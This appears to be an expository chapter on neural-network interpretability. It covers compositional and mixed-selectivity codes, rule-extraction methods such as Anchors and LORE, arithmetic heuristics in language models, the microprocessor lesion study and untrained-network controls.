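A compositional code can sometimes be described very briefly. If objects have ten properties with four possible values each, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, kinds of object. A local code needs a unit for each kind, while a compositional code needs only 40. If the network's decision simply adds up the contributions of those properties, a list of 40 weights and a constant explains it for every kind of object, including those absent from the training data. For this reason, Olah considers composition extremely favourable for interpretability. In this case, a code can generalise well and still be easy to state as rules, provided that people can find the features and have names for them.

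The trade-off appears when the right answer depends on particular combinations. Neuroscientists have studied this through *mixed selectivity*, the tendency of a cell to respond to several aspects of a task. The mixture is linear if the cell only adds up its responses to each aspect, and nonlinear if, for example, it responds to red only when the shape is a circle. Nonlinear cells let a later cell solve XOR problems in one step, but they are much harder to describe. When monkeys had to remember two pictures and their order, the patterns of activity recorded in their prefrontal cortex were varied enough for a linear decoder to sort the 24 conditions in almost any way. This variety shrank when the monkeys made mistakes, although a decoder could still tell which pictures they had seen.

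Mice show a similar link with behaviour. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, the direction of the reward depended on the combination of two cues. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, carried 86% less information about this combination when the mouse chose wrongly. However, nonlinear mixing isn't equally strong everywhere. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited amounts in both the dorsolateral prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex.

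*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the brain gives up generalisation in exchange for this flexibility. Monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. After every 50 to 70 trials, the correct actions and the rewards changed for all four images, without warning. The monkeys did badly on the first image after a switch. But they then did better than chance on the other images the first time they saw them after the switch, so they had evidently worked out that the whole context had changed.

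The researchers measured two properties of the recorded activity:

- *Cross-condition generalisation* is the test with the stars. A linear decoder learns to tell the two contexts apart from some types of trial, for instance those that end in a reward, and then has to do so on the others.
- *Shattering dimensionality* is the average accuracy of linear decoders over all ways of splitting the trial types into two equal groups. With eight types of trial there are 35 such splits.

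The better a code generalises across conditions, the fewer ways of splitting those conditions a linear decoder can usually read from it. But Bernardi and colleagues found that several variables generalised across conditions in the hippocampus, two prefrontal areas and simulated networks, while a linear decoder could still read many other splits. They explain this with a square whose corners are moved slightly out of the plane.

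In the coloured-shapes example, black shapes have a first coordinate of 1 and white ones −1, while circles have a second coordinate of 1 and triangles −1. These four points form a square, and no straight line can separate black circles and white triangles from the other two. We then add a third coordinate, which is $d$ for black circles and white triangles and $-d$ for the other two. One decoder learns to tell black from white using only circles and is then tested on triangles. Another learns the XOR rule. The table shows how far the points are from each decoder's boundary, so a larger number means more noise is needed to cause a mistake.

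| $d$ | Colour, learned on circles and tested on triangles | XOR rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

At $d = 0$ the code is purely compositional. At $d = 1$ all four points are equally far apart, as in a local code, and what the decoder learned about colour no longer transfers. In between, both decoders work, so the trade-off is gradual. How much it matters depends on the noise. If noise rarely moves a pattern by more than 0.2, a network with $d = 0.3$ loses almost nothing.

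Other recordings suggest that learning can make a code more general without adding information. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a decoder identified a stimulus's shape about equally well before and after learning, but a decoder trained on one set of stimuli worked better on another set after learning. The code for an XOR combination transferred between the sets from the start, so even a rule about combinations can take a general form. The brain may also use different codes at different moments. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys compared two numbers. Their prefrontal activity first mixed the numbers with details such as their order, but a later signal for "same" or "different" did not depend on the particular numbers and generalised to new pairs.

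Transfer can even be reversed. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder was trained to tell left from right using activity related to a person's own position on a screen. It was correct 73% of the time for the prey the person was chasing, but only 32% of the time for the other prey, when guessing would give 50%. The code for the other prey apparently used the same direction with the opposite sign.

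None of these codes has to be readable unit by unit. Rotating the bent square mixes colour, shape and combination in each unit but leaves every distance in the table unchanged. Bernardi and colleagues rarely found a neuron that responded to only one variable. A researcher can still read such a code along the right directions, as Colin's participants did with the features of ResNet50.

Exceptions are harder to handle than rotation. For objects with ten properties of four values each, 40 weights describe every effect that depends on a single property. But there are 720 combinations of two values and 7,680 combinations of three, and a complete set of rules would need a separate entry for each combination that is an exception in the network's code.

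## How much of a network's behaviour can readable rules capture?

A complete list of a network's exceptions is usually too long to write down, but a researcher can look for rules that describe part of its behaviour. In the simplest methods, a program feeds inputs to the network, records the decisions and searches for rules that fit them, without examining the network's units. The value of these rules depends on how often they are right and how many inputs they apply to.

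### Precision, coverage and fidelity

A rule consists of some conditions on the input and a decision. Its *coverage* is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions. Its *precision* is the share of those inputs for which the network really makes that decision. If $f$ is the network, $d$ the decision and $z$ a random input, a rule with conditions $A$ has

$$\text{coverage} = P(z \text{ meets } A), \qquad \text{precision} = P\big(f(z) = d \mid z \text{ meets } A\big)$$

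Zhou and colleagues used "precision" for a different measure, a property of a unit. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which an explanation predicts the network's own output, so an explanation with perfect fidelity also reproduces every mistake the network makes.

A hypothetical network approves a loan when the sum of two scores, $x + y$, exceeds 1. The scores vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so the network approves half of all inputs.

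| Rule for approval | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ above 0.8 and $y$ above 0.2 | 100% | 16% |
| $x$ above 0.5 and $y$ above 0.5 | 100% | 25% |
| $x$ above 0.41 and $y$ above 0.41 | 95% | 35% |
| $x$ above 0.5 | 75% | 50% |

The top rule is never wrong, because any two scores that satisfy it add up to more than 1, and it covers $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$ of inputs. No rule of this form can be exact and cover more than 25%. Allowing errors on 5% of the inputs a rule covers raises the limit to about 35%. The bottom rule becomes a complete explanation if it is changed to "approve if and only if $x$ is above 0.5". It then wrongly approves 12.5% of all inputs and wrongly rejects another 12.5%, so its fidelity is 75%.

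Several exact rules together cover more. We can cut $x$ into ten slices of width 0.1 and write one rule per slice, for example "if $x$ is between 0.3 and 0.4 and $y$ is above 0.7, approve". The lowest slice has no exact rule, because $y$ would have to exceed 1. The other nine rules cover $0.1 \times (0.1 + 0.2 + \dots + 0.9) = 45\%$ of inputs, which is 90% of approvals. With slices of width 0.01, 99 rules cover 99% of approvals. Halving the share of approvals missed takes about twice as many rules. The number of rules grows much faster as inputs are added. If a decision depended on ten scores, cutting nine of them into ten slices each would give a billion combinations.

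"Approve if $x + y$ exceeds 1" describes the network perfectly in one line. The list of rules is long only because its rules compare single scores with thresholds and can't add them up. So how well readable rules can capture a network depends partly on what a rule may contain. A weighted sum is short, but people find it harder to apply in their heads than a threshold.

### Finding a rule for one decision

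Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, presented a program that looks for a rule around a single decision. In one of their examples, a network judged the review "This movie is not bad" to be positive. The program found the rule that a review containing both "not" and "bad" is positive. To test it, the program kept those two words and replaced others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. The search works as follows:

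1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make a list of candidates by adding one condition that the original input meets, such as the presence of "bad".
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the network on variations of the input that satisfy it. The program spends most of its runs on the candidates that are hardest to rank.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and extend each of them by another condition.
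5. Among all the rules that very probably have a precision of at least 95%, return the one with the widest coverage.

In symbols, the program tries to solve

$$\max_A \; \text{coverage}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\text{precision}(A) \ge 0.95\big) \ge 0.95$$

The two thresholds are separate settings that happen to be equal here. For text, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that the default software looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage, since shorter rules tend to cover more.

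A decision near the boundary between two outcomes may need a very specific rule. One model gave a 57% probability that a man earned more than $50,000 a year, and the rule for this decision had nine conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation. A user can learn from this rule that the case was close, but little else about the model.

Numbers cause a further problem because the program first has to divide them into ranges. The Alan Turing Institute warns that this creates arbitrary thresholds, and that the search may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too strict. In the loan example, suppose the program can only cut the scores at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and has to explain why the network approved an applicant with $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.45$. The best rule is "$x$ above 0.5 and $y$ above 0.25", which has a precision of 92%, so no rule reaches 95%.

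Ribeiro and colleagues also measured precision and coverage on cases the program had not used. For a small neural network with two layers of 50 units, the rules had an average precision of 93% to 97% on three datasets. Their average coverage was 16.6% for predicting whether a loan would go bad, 7.6% for predicting income and 1.1% for predicting whether a released prisoner would be rearrested. A set of rules chosen to overlap as little as possible covers more cases, and ten such rules covered about half of the cases in one test with another type of model. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that coverage was relatively high for simple models built from decision trees but not for a more complex one, as we would expect from the loan example.

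### What people learn from the rules

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw a model's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new inputs or answered "I don't know". For comparison, some explanations came from LIME, an earlier method that approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum. The table shows the results after one explanation. In the last two tasks, the model answered questions about a picture.

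| Task | Explanation | Share of cases in which students made a prediction | Share of those predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% |
| | Weighted sum | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| | Rule | 43.1% | 100.0% |
| Rearrest | None | 63.5% | 83.1% |
| | Weighted sum | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| | Rule | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Picture 1 | None | 39.8% | 61.5% |
| | Weighted sum | 71.5% | 57.5% |
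| | Rule | 31.9% | 93.0% |
| Picture 2 | None | 30.8% | 68.4% |
| | Weighted sum | 54.2% | 76.3% |
| | Rule | 27.3% | 98.9% |

With rules, students were rarely wrong and took less than half as long over each income prediction as with weighted sums, but they made far fewer predictions. Multiplying the two columns for the income task shows that students with a weighted sum predicted roughly 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while those with a rule predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. Students mainly learned from the rules when not to guess, which is valuable if a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction. Rules didn't always make students more accurate. After a second explanation for the income task, students with rules were right 87.4% of the time and those with weighted sums 89.9%.

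Rules can also expose strange behaviour. For one picture, the rule was that the model answers "dog" to a question containing "What". It gave this answer even to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

A precise rule may still be unstable, meaning that another run of the program would return a different one. If a loan applicant's two scores are both 0.9, the widest exact rule is "$x$ above 0.5 and $y$ above 0.5", which covers 25%. But "$x$ above 0.6 and $y$ above 0.4" covers 24%, and so does the same rule with the scores swapped. The program estimates precision from random samples, so it could easily return any of the three. A user who sees either of the last two might conclude that one score needs to be higher than the other, although the network treats them identically.

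### Local trees and global copies

A rule for a rejected applicant doesn't directly tell that person what would have led to approval. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, designed a method called LORE that provides both. It first generates about 1,000 artificial neighbours of the input $q$, half with the same decision and half with the opposite one. A genetic algorithm produces them by starting from copies of $q$, mixing and randomly changing their values, and keeping the versions with the highest scores over ten rounds. For neighbours with the same decision, the score of a version $z$ is

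$$[f(z) = f(q)] + \big(1 - d(q, z)\big) - [z = q]$$

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if false, and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. The best neighbours are therefore close to $q$ but not identical to it. For the other half, the program rewards a different decision instead of the same one.

LORE then trains a decision tree on the neighbours. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "is the applicant older than 25?", that leads to a decision. The path that $q$ takes through the tree is the rule. Paths to the opposite decision show what would have to change, and LORE keeps those that require the fewest changes. In an example by Guidotti and colleagues, the rule for refusing a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is "aged 25 or under, a clerk, and an income of at most 900". The tree's decision would change if the income were above 900 or if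 the applicant had a different kind of job.

*Global extraction* trains one decision tree to copy the network on all inputs, as Craven and Shavlik did in 1996. Guidotti and colleagues compared a global tree with LORE's local trees, averaging the results over neural networks and two other types of model.

| Data | Type of tree | Agreement with the model on the case to be explained | Fidelity score (F1) | Average depth of the tree |
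|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Local | 94.2% | 0.992 | 4.7 |
| | Global | 90.2% | 0.935 | 12 |
| Credit | Local | 92.5% | 0.988 | 5.0 |
| | Global | 88.0% | 0.571 | 6 |

The fidelity scores exaggerate the advantage of local trees. They use the F1 measure, which focuses on one of the two decisions and can be low when that decision is rare. On the credit data, the global tree scored only 0.571 although it agreed with the models on 88% of the same cases. The local trees were scored on artificial neighbours, which are designed to contain both decisions equally often. It is fairer to compare agreement on the case being explained, where the local trees are only about four percentage points better. They are also shallower, so their rules have fewer conditions.

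LORE's average quality didn't depend much on how it measured distance. On the credit data, agreement was 93.8% with one measure and 96.6% with another, and the trees were about equally deep. This is weak evidence of stability, because similar averages don't guarantee that an applicant would get the same rule each time.

In the loan example, a global tree can cut $x$ into ten slices and, in each slice, place the threshold for $y$ in the middle of the range where the decision changes. Its fidelity is then 97.5%, and all its errors lie close to the line $x + y = 1$. These borderline applicants are often the ones who most want an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly object to global copies because users can't tell where the copy is faithful.

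### A bag of heuristics

All of these rules describe which decisions a network makes, so two networks that make the same decisions in different ways would get the same rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for rules in the units themselves to find out whether language models do sums by following a general procedure or by remembering answers. They studied four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =", using only problems that the model solved.

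The researchers first used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model raise the logit of the answer. About 200 units in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. They then plotted each unit's activation for every pair of numbers, and many plots had simple patterns. For example, one unit is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's remainder after division, to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers.

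None of these rules gives the answer alone, but a few together can. Suppose one unit adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Then the logit of 158 rises by 3, and that of every other number by at most 2. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a *bag of heuristics*, because the rules are simple and largely unrelated, and work in no particular order.

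A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one type of rule. A match only had to exceed 60%, and trying many rules gave the program many chances to find one that fit, so lesioning the units (setting them to zero) provides better evidence. When the researchers lesioned all units of one type, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which that rule applied, and by less on other problems. Lesioning the units whose rules applied to a particular problem also did much more harm than lesioning the same number of units whose rules did not.

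The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Problems that it got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, so the mistakes do not seem to come from too few rules applying. Together, however, those units raised the correct answer's logit slightly less. Part of the reason is that a unit often does not activate on some problems that its rule covers. A high-fidelity explanation would have to include these exceptions, so its rules would no longer be simple.

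Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether models also use the same units for word problems and Python code. A model can be much better in one format than another. Llama-3-8B, for instance, solved 97% of a set of multiplications written as code but only 75% of those written in ordinary symbols. In three Llama models, the researchers found important units common to all formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, they copied these units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while patching random units corrected almost none.

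Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails because a common circuit is in the wrong state. But a linear probe could already read the answer from many of the layers involved, so the inserted activations may simply have carried the right answer. The rules also changed between formats more than the word "invariant" suggests. In Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared units for addition matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with only 20–25% for the other operations.

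Other researchers think that language models do use a general procedure. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews the evidence on both sides, and *Close enough?* (2026) describes two rival accounts. In one, a model has separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds. In the other, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, it represents numbers along a helix, a spiral that rises as the numbers grow. If each turn covers ten numbers, 7 is 0.7 of a turn and 5 is 0.5. Adding the angles gives 1.2 turns, so the last digit of the sum is 2.

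The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly be the same thing described at different levels. A unit that is active for all results ending in 8 could be responding to one angle on the helix, and a unit that is active for results from 150 to 180 could be responding to its height. In that case, a short description of a few directions would cover many unit-by-unit rules, although it would be geometric rather than a list of conditions. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features exist but consider them only part of the mechanism.

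Researchers can compare explanations of a model's behaviour by measuring how well each predicts the model's answers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for several explanations set out in advance, including the correct rule for comparing quantities ("unit" here means a unit of measurement). The results can't exclude exact calculation, which a model may use alongside heuristics.

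### Units built from logic

Instead of searching for rules in a finished model, a designer can build units that can only compute logical operations. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, tried this in a language model with 125 million weights. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. Each logical unit in Oskin's model computes two such values, $A$ and $B$, from the residual stream, and produces

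$$A \cdot B \quad \text{("A and B")}, \qquad A \cdot (1 - B) \quad \text{("A and not B")}$$

If $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72, so the unit mostly signals "A and not B". These units took up a quarter of each feed-forward layer's weights, and ordinary units used the rest.

The logic reduced general performance only slightly. After one pass through the training data, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 19.11, compared with 19.00 for an ordinary model of the same size. On BLiMP, the grammar test used in the localiser studies, the model scored 78.8% and the ordinary one 80.7%. This gap grew to 3.3 points after a second pass.

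But fewer than ten units in the whole model clearly used the logic to combine two conditions, nearly all of them in the first layer. In later layers, $B$ was usually close to 0.5 whatever the input, so both outputs were about half of $A$. In the clearest example of a unit that combines conditions, $A$ is high for common tokens such as "the" and commas, and the "A and not B" output picks out words such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo". For most other units, we know the operation but not what $A$ and $B$ stand for, because each is a direction in a distributed code.

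Lesioning even a readable unit changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), because many other units carry the same feature. Oskin therefore removed the feature's whole direction from the first layer's output. Removing the direction that distinguishes common words from content words did 148 times as much harm as removing a random direction, and removing the one that marks sentence boundaries did 228 times as much. Activity in one of these units is therefore good evidence that the model is using the feature, but one can't say that the unit caused the prediction.

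A model made entirely of logical units would be a more attractive explanation, but Oskin couldn't train one. With half of the feed-forward weights in logical units, training finished with a perplexity of 21.6. With three-quarters, training collapsed after about 136,000 steps, and with only logical units, it collapsed after about 16,000. Oskin suspects that values of $A$ and $B$ very close to 0 or 1 leave almost no gradient for training. Oskin tried each setting only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

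The most readable units came from an addition that lets the model refer to earlier tokens. If $M_t$ is the value of a condition at token $t$, the unit keeps a fading memory of it:

$$E_t = \max(M_t,\, \gamma E_{t-1})$$

Oskin started $\gamma$ near 0.99, which makes the memory last for many tokens, but training shortened its typical half-life to about 1.5 tokens. Some of these units respond to a comparative, such as "taller", and help predict the "than" that often follows. Such units make up only a few percent of the network, but they are a rare case in which a person can state both what a unit detects and what it does with the information. The best version scored 81.0% on BLiMP, about the same as the ordinary model after one pass.

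### Units as reasons

A rule either applies or it doesn't, which suits polysemantic units badly. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, instead measure how strongly a unit speaks for or against a statement, such as "this image shows a 3". They run a sample of inputs through the network and store the unit's activation for each, which gives its *reasons vector* $r$. They then treat the unit as evidence about which input is present. If all inputs are equally likely at first, input $k$ gets a new weight of $e^{r_k}$. The unit's strength for a statement is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of that statement rise:

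$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}$$

Suppose a sample has four images, two of which show a 3. The unit's activations are 2 and 1 for the images of a 3 and 0 for the other two. The odds of a 3 rise from 1 to $(e^2 + e^1)/(1 + 1) \approx 5.05$, so the strength is about 0.81. The same unit can have a different strength for "this image shows an 8". Researchers can also add up the vectors of several units to interpret them as a group.

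Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the last layer, they picked the five coordinates that most strongly supported the model's verdict and pushed them far in the opposite direction. They also set the five that most strongly opposed it to their average values. This reversed 97.9% of correct positive verdicts and 98.6% of correct negative ones.

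The method clearly found coordinates that influence the network's answer, but the test was fairly easy because there were only two possible answers, the last layer feeds directly into the logits, and each coordinate's new activation was its mean minus five or seven times its current value. On handwritten digits, where the researchers tried to produce one particular wrong answer out of ten, changing 20 units succeeded about 60% of the time for most digits.

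A unit's strength can also hide how rarely it responds. Suppose 100 images in a set of 1,000 show a 3. A unit with an activation of 3 on every image of a 3 and 0 on the rest has a strength of 1.5. A unit with an activation of 10 on just one image of a 3 and 0 on the rest has a strength of 2.7, because $e^{10}$ outweighs everything else. The second unit scores higher even though it misses 99 of the 100 cases. The butterfly unit in AlexNet similarly looked excellent when judged by its strongest activations. A user would need to know a unit's coverage as well as its strength.

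### Simplifying one condition at a time

A researcher can also look for the simplest model that works in a limited set of circumstances, covering more than one decision but less than the whole network. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, call explanations in this middle range *semi-local*, such as one that covers a whole class of images. In the loan example, a researcher might only care about applicants with $x$ between 0.45 and 0.55. The rule "approve if $y$ is above 0.5" has a fidelity of 97.5% for them, but does much worse on everyone else.

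Neuroscientists have derived readable rules from detailed computer simulations of cells in the rat's cortex. Each simulated cell receives input at thousands of connections, and its branches contain many kinds of ion channel. The researchers considered only one condition, in which something touches a whisker of an anaesthetised rat. They grouped the incoming signals by arrival time, distance from the cell body, and whether they excited or inhibited the cell. Then they searched for the weights that best predicted when the cell would fire.

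Three features were enough to predict a neuron's responses to passive whisker touch with 97% accuracy: where on the cell the inputs arrive, how recently they arrived, and whether the cell has just fired. The reduced model adds up the weighted inputs, subtracts a penalty for recent firing, and converts the result into a probability. Seven simulated cells with very different shapes and channels all performed essentially this calculation. The 97% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the cells fire, because a model that never predicted firing would be just as accurate for a cell that is silent 97% of the time. The result also holds only for passive touch, and predicting responses when an animal actively moves its whiskers requires more features.

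One of the neuroscientists has proposed the same approach for language models, for example to study what a model does when deception would be useful to it, but the proposal did not include a test on a language model. A researcher would have to specify when deception is useful precisely enough to collect examples, which is much harder than specifying a touch on a whisker. The arithmetic studies come closest to this approach because they restrict the inputs to short problems with small whole numbers. But they start from the units and end with thousands of them, whereas the reduction of the cortical cells started from the inputs and kept only what was needed to predict the output.

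## What happens when these methods are tried on systems that are already understood?

The neuroscientists who reduced simulated cortical cells to a simple rule could check the rule because they had the cells' equations. Nobody can check an explanation of a language model in this way. A plausible account of a model may be correct, or the method that produced it may produce plausible accounts of almost anything. Researchers have therefore tried such methods on systems whose workings they already know, and on networks that have learned nothing.

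### A microprocessor in place of a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like the description engineers already have of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. This unit contains adders, each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

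Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to run real games on a simulated copy. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated only the first ten seconds of each game because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play them.

They lesioned every transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip still drew the game's first frame.

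| Games that failed | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because a transistor does something like helping to add two bits, and a game depends on it only because of the instructions the game happens to run before its first frame. Jonas and Kording doubt that the result would carry over to other games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Pitfall needs would form a double dissociation, even though no part of the chip is devoted to either game.

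Recording single transistors was no more helpful. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switches from off to on as the spikes of a nerve cell, and compared how often they occurred with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn. A few transistors switched much more often at certain levels of brightness. But none of the five examples in the paper has a direct role in setting brightness, and this pattern probably reflects differences between stages of the game. Average activity over patches of the chip looked much like brain recordings, with a different rhythm in each patch, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

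Analyzing the joint activity of all the transistors gave better results. Jonas and Kording split this activity into six components and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components matched the clock that coordinates the chip, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They also tested whether activity in one patch of the chip helps predict later activity in another. The test correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the chip's status bits, but when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers.

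The methods did find some true things, but someone who didn't already know the design could not have told the true findings from the misleading ones, or used either to work out the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. Jonas and Kording chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable result, and they needed the engineers' list of signals to interpret those components.

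Even a correct localisation can explain very little. In a parable by Brown, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and picks out the few that have trouble only with their video output. All of these have damaged video cards. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but this doesn't explain how the card works.

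### How far the comparison holds

A chip's behaviour depends on its program as well as its wiring, which limits what the lesions could have revealed. All three games ran on the same chip, so the transistors were the same for Donkey Kong and Pitfall. Only the programs differed, and the lesions did not change those. In a trained network, the weights contain what the network has learned, so the chip is more like the computer that runs the network than the network itself.

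According to Anixneuseis' *Through a glass, darkly*, a reprint of an Economist article, the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux pointed out that the 6502 chip handles information one step at a time, while brains do many things at once. The lesion results support this. For 44% of the transistors, removing just one stopped every game, whereas some language models keep their exam scores after losing 40% of their layers. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. Nobody knows this about trained networks either, so a method that can't recover such a hierarchy may not be missing anything in them.

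Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain, but many of the differences should have made their task easier. The chip has one type of transistor, no random noise and only a few thousand parts, and they could record or alter any of them. They attribute their poor results partly to their choice of behaviour, since even the start of a game uses many kinds of operation. They argue that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can isolate an operation fairly easily, for instance by using two prompts that differ in one word. The study is therefore a better argument against lesioning a model and measuring its score on a broad exam than against lesions in general.

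### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels whose signal was significantly related to the task. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. If a scan has 60,000 voxels and each has a 0.1% chance of passing the test by accident, about 60 will pass. The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of voxels.

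*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to artificial networks, with an untrained network in place of the salmon. This network has the same design as the one under study but random weights, so any explanation of learned behaviour that a method finds in it must be false. The paper lists many methods that have failed this test. Heat maps of the pixels that matter to a classifier can look just as convincing after someone randomises its weights. Searches for circuits have also returned explanations of random networks.

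The proposed remedy is to run the whole method on many untrained copies and compare the results. Let $T$ be the score of an explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $B$ be the number of untrained copies. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of untrained copies that score at least } T}{B + 1}$$

If all 20 copies score below $T$, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The test therefore takes little compute for many methods, because the researcher only has to train the probes.

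The researchers tried it on probes of BERT with 100 untrained copies. Probes for whether a sentence from a film review was positive did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes of the untrained copies in any layer. This is less damning than it sounds, because even random weights give each word its own vector, and the average over a sentence preserves much of the information about which words it contains. A probe can then itself learn that "superb" suggests a positive sentence. The trained model's advantage also grew towards the later layers, and it might have become significant with more than 1,000 sentences. The result shows that beating chance is weak evidence that a model has *learned* to represent sentiment.

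The result was clearer for parts of speech. The trained model's middle layers beat the untrained copies, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. Other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already present in the vectors that the model assigns to words before its first layer.

The control tests different things depending on which weights the researcher randomises. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the model, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore contribute something to the model's representation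 of location, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited them with nearly all of it.

Hewitt and Liang's random labels test whether a probe is memorising. Comparing the probe's results with those from an untrained network shows how much of its success is due to the model's training. An untrained network would also be a useful control for localisers, since they return a top 1% of units from any network.

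### Networks with a known answer

An untrained network can show that a method finds things that aren't there, but researchers need a trained or hand-built network with a known answer to test whether it finds what is there. Bykov and colleagues used the output units of image classifiers, whose functions are known, and Network Dissection mostly failed to name them correctly. The model with four assigned experts also allows such a test, because its makers decided where each function should go. The localiser based on sums passed, but the theory of mind localiser did poorly. That result is stronger evidence against it than its mixed results in ordinary models, where nobody knew whether there was anything to find.

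Even when a network is fully understood, a search for the circuit behind its behavior may have more than one right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a system with two pathways, each sufficient for the task. In a simple version, the input $X$ is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit search keeps some units, sets the rest to zero and checks whether the output is still correct. The output is correct with A alone and with B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because the two are the same size.

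The researcher can resolve the ambiguity by also using each explanation to predict what happens after a lesion. The table gives the output when $X$ is 1.

| Lesion | Real network | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last explanation is right in every row. The paper calls this problem *overdetermination* and recommends solving it by asking richer questions. Probes have a different problem, *underspecification*, in which many classifiers fit the recorded activations equally well but may classify new ones differently. The solution to that problem is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, which is another reason to prefer linear probes.

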